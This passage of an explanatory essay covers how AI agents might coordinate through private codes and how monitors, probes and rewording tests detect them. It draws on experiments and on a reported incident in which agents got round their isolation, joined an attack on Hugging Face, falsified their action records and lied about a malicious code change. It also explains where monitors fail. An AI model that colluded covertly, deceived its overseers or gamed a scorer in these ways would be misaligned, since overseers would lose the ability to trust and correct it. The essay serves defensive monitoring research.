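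They then gave two copies of a model the same set of stories and told each copy which player was the other copy. The remaining two players were Gemini 2.5 Flash models that hadn't seen the stories. The rate of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a rate of 75% would drop to between 38% and 53%. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a card showing a turkey and gave a clue that only its partner could recognise, an allusion to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories.

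Even so, these models scored only about half the maximum score. They often referred to a story but also described the picture so well that outsiders didn't need the story.

Shared stories helped less in a second game, Attuned, in which each of two two-player teams shares its own stories. The sender sees a point on a scale, such as one from "ephemeral" to "permanent", and gives a clue to its position. The sender's partner guessed closer to the point than the opposing team in only 29% to 37% of rounds. If the stories were useless, each team would guess closer equally often, with ties making up the rest, so these figures give no sign that the stories helped.

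### When nobody tells the models what they share

In the picture game, the models knew who had read the same stories. Real agents with the same file in their prompts might not know they share it. The researchers ran games in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories, but told them so in only some games. The models could remember the previous three rounds, so when they weren't told, they still had a chance to infer it from each other's clues.

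| | Clues that used a story | Awareness of the shared stories | Storyteller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not told | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5, told | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, not told | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

The researchers measured awareness from the models' written reasoning, and found little sign that either model inferred the other had the stories. GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories, and its score fell sharply. Gemini kept using them, apparently because they were in its prompt and influenced its clues, and it scored no worse than before.

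This is reassuring about deliberate codes, since agents can't plan to exploit shared context they haven't identified. But Gemini's result suggests that a model can, without planning to, write messages that only some readers understand. A monitor that searched the model's reasoning for signs of secrecy would probably find none.

### Reading allegories

The study also tested whether models could recognize events that a story only alludes to. The researchers had a model write stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming the events, places or people. Other models then interpreted the stories in the role of a literary critic, a "deep reader" or a historian. Only the historian's instructions said to look for historical connections. In some trials, the prompt also named the author or the reader the model was playing. The table shows how often two of the models identified the right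 event.

| | No names | Author's name | Reader's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic | 26% | 34% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as historian | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-5 as critic | 62% | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-5 as historian | 93% | 96% | 95% |

The paper highlights Gemini's rise from 26% to 73%, but this compares a critic who has no names with a historian who has the reader's name. Telling the model to look for history accounted for 37 points of the increase, and the name added the other 10.

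Names helped partly because the researchers matched them to the event, so that an allegory of Indian history came with an Indian name. A monitor usually knows who sent a message and could use similar hints, but the sender's name might also lead it to see hidden politics in harmless messages. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because every story alluded to an event.

The study's hardest task, The Aesopian Author, provides some evidence on this question. An author model writes up to ten stories about a banned topic, such as democracy. It succeeds if a critic recognises the topic while a state inquisitor sees only praise for the regime. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both readers. The critic had all the author's earlier stories, while the inquisitor had a profile of the author and its own notes on past readings.

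GPT-5 did best, with an average of 2.2 successes. A control author that wrote only approved stories "succeeded" 0.4 times and got both readers to see the banned topic another 0.3 times. The critic therefore found dissent in about 7% of stories that weren't meant to contain any. Some of GPT-5's successes may also come from the critic finding dissent that wasn't intended. They always involved text that wasn't a story, such as dry manuals. The critic took one set of manuals as the author's protest at being silenced, which GPT-5 may or may not have intended.

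The two readers were the same model, yet they disagreed about 37% of GPT-5's texts. Their roles and background information must account for much of the disagreement, which supports the point that even an identical model can miss a message if it lacks the context. But when the profile described the author as disloyal, GPT-5 never got a story past the inquisitor.

All of these models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The largest reasoning models in the study tended to outperform smaller ones, so current models are probably better at this, though nobody seems to have published their scores.

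### Conventions that nobody planned

Agents can develop a shared vocabulary without a shared file. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The agents remembered their own recent encounters but couldn't see what the rest of the population was doing. The populations still settled on a common name.

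Sometimes an outsider could have predicted which name would win. When the options were the 26 letters of the alphabet, individual Llama 3 agents with no memory favoured "A", and so did the populations. In other cases the group developed a preference that its members didn't have individually, so a monitor's operator couldn't discover it by questioning one agent. According to City St George's, the university of the study's senior author, Andrea Baronchelli, small, committed groups of agents could also tip a whole population towards a new name.

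*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a later paper in which changing the number of agents could strengthen, create or reverse a bias. The names in these games had no hidden meaning, since the agents only had to choose the same one. The experiments show how a group can come to share a word, but a code also needs the word to stand for something.

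In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent could see an imaginary alien's symptoms, another had the treatment guide, and every character in their messages used up time. When they had plenty of time, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote ordinary English. Under time pressure, and with a chance to discuss each round afterwards, they often developed a shorthand. In one run, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The agents had no opponent and no reason to hide anything.

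The team then replaced one agent with a newcomer, which is the nearest thing yet to a test of a monitor. The newcomer saw up to ten earlier rounds, including what the agents did after each message, but not the discussions in which they had agreed on the shorthand. On average, newcomers did better the more rounds they saw, but the results varied a lot. With one of Opus 4.7's codes, the original pair succeeded in 94% of rounds, and a pair with a newcomer succeeded in 55%. With one of GPT 5.4's codes, the original pair succeeded in 85% of rounds, and a pair with a newcomer succeeded in 97%.

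Newcomers could also ask what a term meant, which a monitor can't. As they saw more history, they asked less often about terms made of meaningful parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds, but just as often about arbitrary labels such as "P4". A monitor would presumably get stuck on those labels. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same history and asking it to translate the messages without taking part.

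A monitor may not need to be as capable as the agents. Llama 3.3 70B never developed its own shorthand, but it learned to use some of Sonnet 4.6's. It did so much less well than the stronger newcomers.

### Shorthand that saves effort

*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports a similar result in a much looser setting. In *Emergence World 2*, the New York company Emergence ran eight simulated worlds of ten agents each for up to 16 days. Seven worlds used a single model each, and the eighth used a mixture. Within days, the company's researchers couldn't understand almost 55% of the messages in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world. In the Qwen and Mistral worlds, the figure stayed below 5% for nearly the whole experiment.

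Some of the expressions looked like ordinary English. In the mixed world, "cold read" meant an independent check that settled a dispute, and the agents used it 1,472 times. The phrase is closer to an in-group code than "@L12gA" is, because a reader can see at once that "@L12gA" needs decoding. But a monitor with access to the whole world would have hundreds of examples to learn from, and Llama 3.3 needed only ten posts to define most incel slang.

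Baronchelli points out that the experiment doesn't show the agents hiding their conversations deliberately, so the headline's claim that they were shutting humans out goes beyond the evidence. Some of the puzzling messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon with no clear referent. The article also mentions episodes of deliberate deception, but an agent can deceive in plain English.

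Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, notes that agents used less slang and jargon when different models took part. You would expect this if shared training helps new terms catch on. But only one world had a mix of models, and Emergence ran each world once.

Models can also write shorthand for themselves. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's (2026) report on the model's testing. During long stretches of training in a few environments, the model's reasoning filled with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to a more normal style just before the model used a tool or answered a person. Anthropic found little sign of deception in an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The passage Belshaw quotes is about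 moving playing cards around, and he thinks it looks more like compression than a language.

In *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026), the computer scientist Mark Riedl likewise explains such shorthand as a way to work faster. Some researchers now pursue it on purpose. *When LLMs Develop Languages* presents compact notations that agents create to save computation, regardless of whether people can read them. An investigator who can't read a record faces the same problem whatever the reason for the shorthand.

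### Has anyone caught agents using a code to hide?

There seems to be no documented case of deployed agents using a private code to hide something from people. Outside language experiments, the best-documented shorthand between agents comes from an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

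The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared resources. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they thought the automated scorer would disqualify it. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) calls the incident a prominent example of agents developing language. The messages METR reproduces are mostly compressed English, but the investigators found them hard to interpret without a lot of context.

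Because there was so much material, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. The same model powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and that it once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A monitor built on the agents' own model may therefore judge their conduct too leniently, even if it understands their words well.

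Agents concealed some of what they did during the incident, but METR's examples don't involve coded vocabulary. Agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they said their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. One agent also lied about a malicious change to Hugging Face's code by giving it a harmless-sounding description.

Agents have publicly proposed secret languages on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post. A podcast, *AI Agents Tried to Invent a Post-Human Language, And Reinvented Cherokee* (2026), discusses a study that counted 59 Moltbook posts apparently proposing new languages to avoid oversight. The count is a minimum, since the study left out comments and relied on keywords. But the proposals don't show that agents used these languages, and people may have prompted the agents to suggest them. Li (2026)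 used the timing of posts to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting, and found that Moltbook's viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. Fortune (2026) compares the alarm to the misleading headlines about a Facebook experiment in 2017.

In *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of agents learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding, even though their instructions forbade it and a monitor read every message. The receiving agent could extract information that it missed when it had no experience with the sender.

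Anthropic reports that its monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. This is useful evidence about behaviour a monitor can recognise, such as tampering with files, but weaker evidence about private codes, because a monitor without the key could miss one and produce the same result.

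## Can covert coordination be caught without decoding the messages?

A hidden message is only useful if it changes what somebody does, so a monitor without the key can look for the change in behaviour instead of decoding the message. US regulators faced covert coordination of this kind in the 1990s, when companies began using the last digits of their bids to warn each other off.

### Signals in the last three digits

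In 1994, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies for wireless services. It sold many licences at once over several rounds of bidding, and after each round it published every bid and the name of the bidder. Its rules prohibited companies that wanted the same markets from discussing their strategies, but the companies could read each other's bids.

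Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe how bidders used the last three digits of their bids to signal to rivals in an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions, so choosing those digits cost almost nothing. Every market had a number, which a bidder could put in the digits. USWest and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the top bid since round 24. McLeod had to raise its bid by $58,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest outbid it and also bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown. McLeod made no further bids for Rochester.

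The FCC and the Department of Justice noticed such bids while the auction was running. One bidder, High Plains, also asked the FCC to disqualify another, Mercury, for the same practice. The bids were easier to catch because they were public and the key was just a list of market numbers. Even so, the digits alone are weak evidence, because there were 493 markets and about half of all possible three-digit endings match some market's number. The bids on Waterloo and Marshalltown look like signals because both ended in the number of the market that McLeod and the bidder were fighting over, and both raised McLeod's costs in other markets.

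Cramton and Schwartz found that six of the 153 bidders regularly signalled, either with digits or by retaliating without them. Those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. For licences open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. But prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won after signalling. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that companies signalled where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down elsewhere. They stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

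An investigator can often test whether a message affected what an AI agent did. If the operator has kept the agent's prompt, the investigator can change one message in it and run the agent again. Nobody could go back and change the digits to see whether McLeod would still have given up on Rochester.

### Comparing how much a message helps

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose comparing how much a message helps its intended reader with how much it helps an outsider. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The outsider, which they call the sentinel, should be about as capable as the receiver but lack the key. The comparison works like this:

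1. Choose a task that the hidden message might help with.
2. Measure the receiver's score on the task without the message and then with it. The difference is the receiver's gain.
3. Measure the outsider's gain in the same way.
4. Subtract the outsider's gain from the receiver's.

Dividing by the receiver's gain puts the result on a scale with a maximum of 1:

gap = 1 − (outsider's gain / receiver's gain)

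The gap is 0 when a message helps the receiver and an outsider equally, and 1 when it helps only the receiver. For example, reading the buying agent's comparison of a quote to "the Rotterdam order" would make an accounts agent that had read the supplier file better at rejecting bad suppliers, but it would not help an outsider without the file.

Current models have limited ability to hide information in text, so Anwar and colleagues had to create the codes themselves. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips while writing code words in their reasoning. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another used those words and also "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model was also the receiver, so it was in effect sending messages to itself.

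| Code words the receiver uses | Code words the outsider knows | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Same as the outsider | Same as the receiver | About 0 |

In the third row, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the outsider's by 37, so the gap is 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. The outsider did well despite not knowing half the words, presumably because it could work some of them out. The gap also narrowed when an outsider was allowed to reason for longer, and the outsider more often stated what the code words meant.

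The test can give the wrong answer if the outsider is badly chosen. When the outsider was a small model and the reasoning was in plain English, the small model gained more than the receiver because it had more room to improve. This makes the gap negative, which could cancel out the effect of a real hidden message.

The choice of task also matters. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the letters in some reasoning but left the numbers intact. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the maths problem, because the numbers were enough, but it rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. An auditor who doesn't know what the agents are doing might easily pick a task on which the message makes no difference.

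A gap of zero also doesn't mean that a message is harmless. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications negatively if the applicant was English and positively if the applicant was Welsh, without mentioning nationality. The summaries passed on a biased decision, but any capable model could pick up the tone, so there was no positive gap. Innocent messages also seem likely to produce positive gaps. For example, a note from one tax specialist to another will help a specialist more than a generalist. The outsider therefore needs all the legitimate knowledge that the receiver has, which may be hard to arrange.

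### Checking whether the partner reacts to the exact words

A message can contain a code that nobody acts on, so *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures what the partner does. Rewording a message without changing its meaning should not affect how an ordinary reader behaves, but it may change the behavior of a partner that was relying on a code in the wording.

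The test used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all played by the same DeepSeek model. Two of the sellers shared a bonus. In some markets they also had a code, in which a message starting with S meant "hold your price" and one starting with L meant "lower it". After the market finished, Denamganaï replayed the prompts the partner had received, with the original message and with a reworded one. The outsider was a fresh copy of the model with the same role and public history as the partner, but without the partner's secret instructions and notes.

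Here is one turn with invented numbers. The message is "Supply looks steady this hour", and the reworded version is "There is no change in supply this hour". Each agent answers each version ten times.

| | Lower | Hold | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, original message | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Partner, reworded message | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Outsider, original message | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Outsider, reworded message | 3 | 4 | 3 |

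The measure of change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

change = ½ × Σ |share with original − share with reworded|

For the partner, this is ½ × (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.5. For the outsider, it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1. Some of this difference is chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If two sets of answers to the original message differ by 0.1 for each agent, subtracting that leaves 0.4 for the partner and 0 for the outsider, a gap of 0.4.

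In the first experiment, the measured figures for the markets with a code averaged 0.615 for the partner and 0.000 for the outsider over 40 turns. A second experiment covered five kinds of market, with ten of each. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages and judged whether the sellers were colluding.

| Kind of market | Gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged by Claude, out of 10 |
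|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 |
| Shared bonus | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 |
| Shared bonus and openly stated plans | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 |
| Code and openly stated plans | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 9 |

The gap was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. Claude flagged nearly everything, but when it read only the messages of the seller sending the signals, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

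Some of Claude's nine flags in the first row may be correct, though. Nobody had told those sellers to collude, but they talked openly about price floors, and a competition regulator might well call that collusion. The rewording test did not flag this talk because it is designed to detect only private codes. It also found nothing in the markets where two sellers had no code but shared a bonus, which could lead them to keep prices up.

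The results come from one model in one market. The signalling seller's messages were scripted, so the results don't show that an agent would invent such a code. The partner also had no indication that anyone might test it.

The main weakness for in-group codes is that rewording a message removes only codes that depend on the wording. Changing "cosmopolitans" to "worldly people" removes the dog whistle. But if "the printer is out of toner" becomes "the printer needs a new cartridge", a partner who knows that toner means auditors may still understand. The remark about Rotterdam would also survive. If both agents react only to the meaning, the gap is zero, whatever the partners are planning.

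An auditor could instead replace the whole remark with an unrelated one and see whether the partner's behaviour changes more than the outsider's. This test could catch the toner code, but it would also flag a colleague's innocent reference to last week's meeting, so somebody would still have to find out what the two agents both knew.

### Looking for patterns across many agents

Replaying messages works best when the investigator already suspects a particular pair. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers a platform where agents from many companies meet and any small group of them might be colluding. On a procurement platform, for example, several suppliers' agents could take turns winning contracts at high prices, and each bid would look reasonable by itself.

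The proposed detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether what agents write helps predict who wins, across many runs
- whether results depend on which agent did what, more than chance would allow
- whether agents' choice of words differs from normal usage in that setting
- whether the timing of their messages and actions forms a pattern
- whether their tool calls follow unusual sequences or contain unusual inputs

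For the second kind, the detector shuffles the agents' identities many times to see what chance would produce. Suppose supplier A checks the bidding history just before 14 of the 16 rounds that supplier B wins. Across the shuffles, this count averages 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The real count is then (14 − 8) / 2 = 3 standard deviations above the average, which is suspicious.

A classifier turns the five kinds of evidence into one score. The operator runs it on episodes with no collusion and sets the threshold so that, for instance, only 1% of those episodes score above it.

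Ghanem has not reported any measurements, so nobody knows yet how well this would work. The paper's result figures are placeholders that show what the experiment might find. The auction study remains a better example of what analyzing a whole population can uncover, though its bidders used a simple code with a public key.

Innocent agents could also set off the detector. Shuffling identities is valid only if honest agents are interchangeable, but a supplier with lower production costs will win more often than the others. Agents from different companies may act in step because they use the same model or read the same news. The collusion-free episodes used to set the threshold need to include these situations, or the false-alarm rate will be higher in practice than intended.

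The paper does contain a useful result about the limits of any such detector. Let α be the false-alarm rate and ε the Kullback–Leibler divergence between innocent and colluding behaviour, as far as the monitor can see it. Then

share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(ε / 2)

If ε is 0.005 and α is 1%, no test can catch more than 1% + 5% = 6% of collusion. But if a monitor links 100 independent exchanges of this sort, ε rises to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. A monitor that starts afresh with every session can't combine evidence this way, so Ghanem suggests keeping a summary of each agent's past behaviour.

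Some hidden channels are designed to be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, so a monitor that has only the text cannot detect them better than chance.

### Reading the agents' internal activations

An agent that writes an innocent-looking sentence for a secret reason may still process it differently from an honest agent. The difference may show up in its activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. Researchers can examine these with probes like those Liao and Shi used to test for knowledge of rhyme. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise colluding agents and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test the probes.

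The training data came from 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In the colluding runs, some agents had instructions to push through the worse option unnoticed. The probe gives each agent a score, and the monitor combines the four scores. No method of combining them was best in every test. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so that scores of 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6.

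Rose and colleagues report most results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On committees like those in the training data, the probes reached 1.00 with all four models tested.

The probes did almost as well on a card game that looked nothing like the committees. Two agents privately agreed on a way to signal the card count through ordinary table talk, and one of them used the signals to decide how much to bet. Each of the 20 colluding runs had a new code. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. When Claude Sonnet read the transcripts, it caught only 11 of the 20, even with examples from the probes' training data.

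The probes did worse on new kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding runs for one of the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B. That false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. Even a true rate of 1% would produce far too many false flags if collusion were rare.

The team also tried the probes on agents that had no instructions to collude. Pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way that the researchers counted as collusion, and the agents' written reasoning mentioned it in only two of those rounds. The best of the five probe methods scored 0.73, and three were no better than chance. This may not have been a fair test, since the researchers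 couldn't tell whether the agents were colluding or just using poor judgement.

### Do the probes detect a decision or an instruction?

In NARCBench's main tests, only the colluding agents had instructions to collude. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused. The refusing agents' prompts also contained a sentence saying that they had decided not to take part.

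| Probe and test | AUROC for colluders against refusers |
|---|---|
| Trained the way Rose and colleagues did | 0.46 |
| Also trained on refusers and other innocent agents | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the prompt | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents that chose freely, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The first probe couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers at all. The second seemed perfect, but did little better than chance when the researchers reran the same replies through the model without the instruction or the private messages. Unfamiliar prompts may have caused part of the drop. The researchers trained the last probe on agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to collude, so it couldn't rely on the instruction. It kept more of its accuracy, which suggests that the activations contain some trace of the decision.

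The probes trained on refusers and on free choices still beat every monitor tested that read only the conversation. Before the committee voted, and with a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe trained on refusers caught 86% of attempts and the one trained on free choices caught 45%, while the better of two language models reading the discussion caught 25%. The probe trained the way Rose and colleagues did caught only 6%. Text monitors often had little evidence to use, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target option in public.

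Mohsin and Rahman also show that a test can easily overstate how well a monitor works. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the target option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 if scoring happens after the vote, but it detects nothing before the vote.

Their criticism may also apply to the card game, since those two partners had received instructions and negotiated a code in private. Detecting a secret instruction is still useful if somebody may have given agents one, but anyone who can read the prompts will see it anyway. The probe would mainly help somebody who can read an agent's activations but not its prompts, such as a hosting company that has promised its customers privacy.

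In another, more encouraging experiment, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Probes trained only on instructed agents still detected these ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. The probes might have been detecting some other effect of the agents' training, but they can't have been detecting an instruction to collude.

### What each test needs to see

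| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing how much a message helps | The message, a receiver that the tester can run again, a suitable outsider and a relevant task |
| Rewording the message | The partner's recorded prompts and a way to run its model again |
| Patterns across a population | Messages, tool calls and timing for many agents, plus examples of innocent behaviour |
| Activation probes | The internal activations of every agent |

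A company that runs all the agents on its own models can use any of these. OpenAI was in that position after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A company that rents a closed model from a developer can usually replay prompts, but only the developer can read the activations.

Anwar and colleagues point out that the tester has to be able to observe the agent's response to a replayed message without letting it do real damage, so an agent that moves money needs a simulated bank. The message must also have its effect during the test, because a replay won't reveal a hint that the agent stores today and uses next month.

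The owner of a procurement platform has much less access. It can see the bids, the messages and the calls to its own tools, but not the prompts or models, which belong to the suppliers. It could build an outsider but couldn't rerun the real partner, so at best it could compare what the partner did with what the outsider would have done. A difference might only mean that the supplier has higher costs.

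The platform could require suppliers to cooperate as a condition of entry. Prompts may contain a company's pricing strategy, so an independent auditor would probably have to hold them and run the tests. Ghanem suggests that companies could also give auditors limited access to activations. Honest suppliers might agree, but a supplier colluding on purpose could refuse or hand over altered records, so the auditor would need some way to check that the records were complete.

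### Is it better to limit what agents can gain?

The FCC changed its auction rules to make signaling harder, rather than relying on catching every signal. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) reports that the FCC soon stopped letting bidders type in their own amounts. Bidders instead chose from a short menu, typically of nine bids, so they could no longer put a market number in the last digits. The FCC also limited how often companies could withdraw bids.

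This closed the channel but didn't stop the retaliation. In a 2006 auction that used the menus, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had the top bid. That was T-Mobile's only bid for Columbia, and it may have been a warning sent without a code. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again.

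In 2008, the FCC hid the bidders' names until the auction was over, which made it much harder to punish a particular rival. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held under different rules and concluded that the rule changes seemed to limit collusion, but they were cautious because the licences and the industry had also changed between auctions.

Some companies argued that anonymity would hurt small bidders, whose lenders were reassured by seeing which other companies were bidding. Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that it would make the auction less efficient.

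For AI agents, the case for limits is stronger in some ways. A limit can work even if nobody has the key, and it doesn't require access to another company's model. It can reduce the damage from codes that depend on meaning and from agents that collude because they share a bonus, both of which the rewording test misses. It also avoids false accusations over innocent messages. Rose and colleagues conclude that designers should build systems in which collusion stays detectable, since no monitor can be sure of catching it every time. Ghanem recommends combining monitoring with limits on how fast agents can act, and notes that tools that accept only structured inputs leave less room for hidden messages than those that accept free text.

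But the FCC's job was unusually easy because a bid is just a number and the agency wrote the rules of the auction. Agents that plan a project together need to exchange explanations, files and code, and most of these agents would be useless if they could choose from only nine messages. Limits also have to target the right behavior, since a cap on the size of payments won't stop two agents from passing on confidential data.

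Detection can help with that choice. The FCC knew to remove the last digits of bids because people had noticed bidders using them to signal each other. Even a monitor with many false alarms can serve this purpose, since a designer can find weak rules by studying patterns that would never justify punishing anyone.

Limiting what agents can do therefore seems the better first defence when most of the risk comes from a few actions that the operator controls, such as awarding contracts, paying suppliers or granting access to data. If the buying agent and the accounts agent can approve a payment together, the company could require a third approval from somebody who has seen the invoice but not their messages. The two agents would then need a genuine invoice to get the money, whatever they meant by "Rotterdam".
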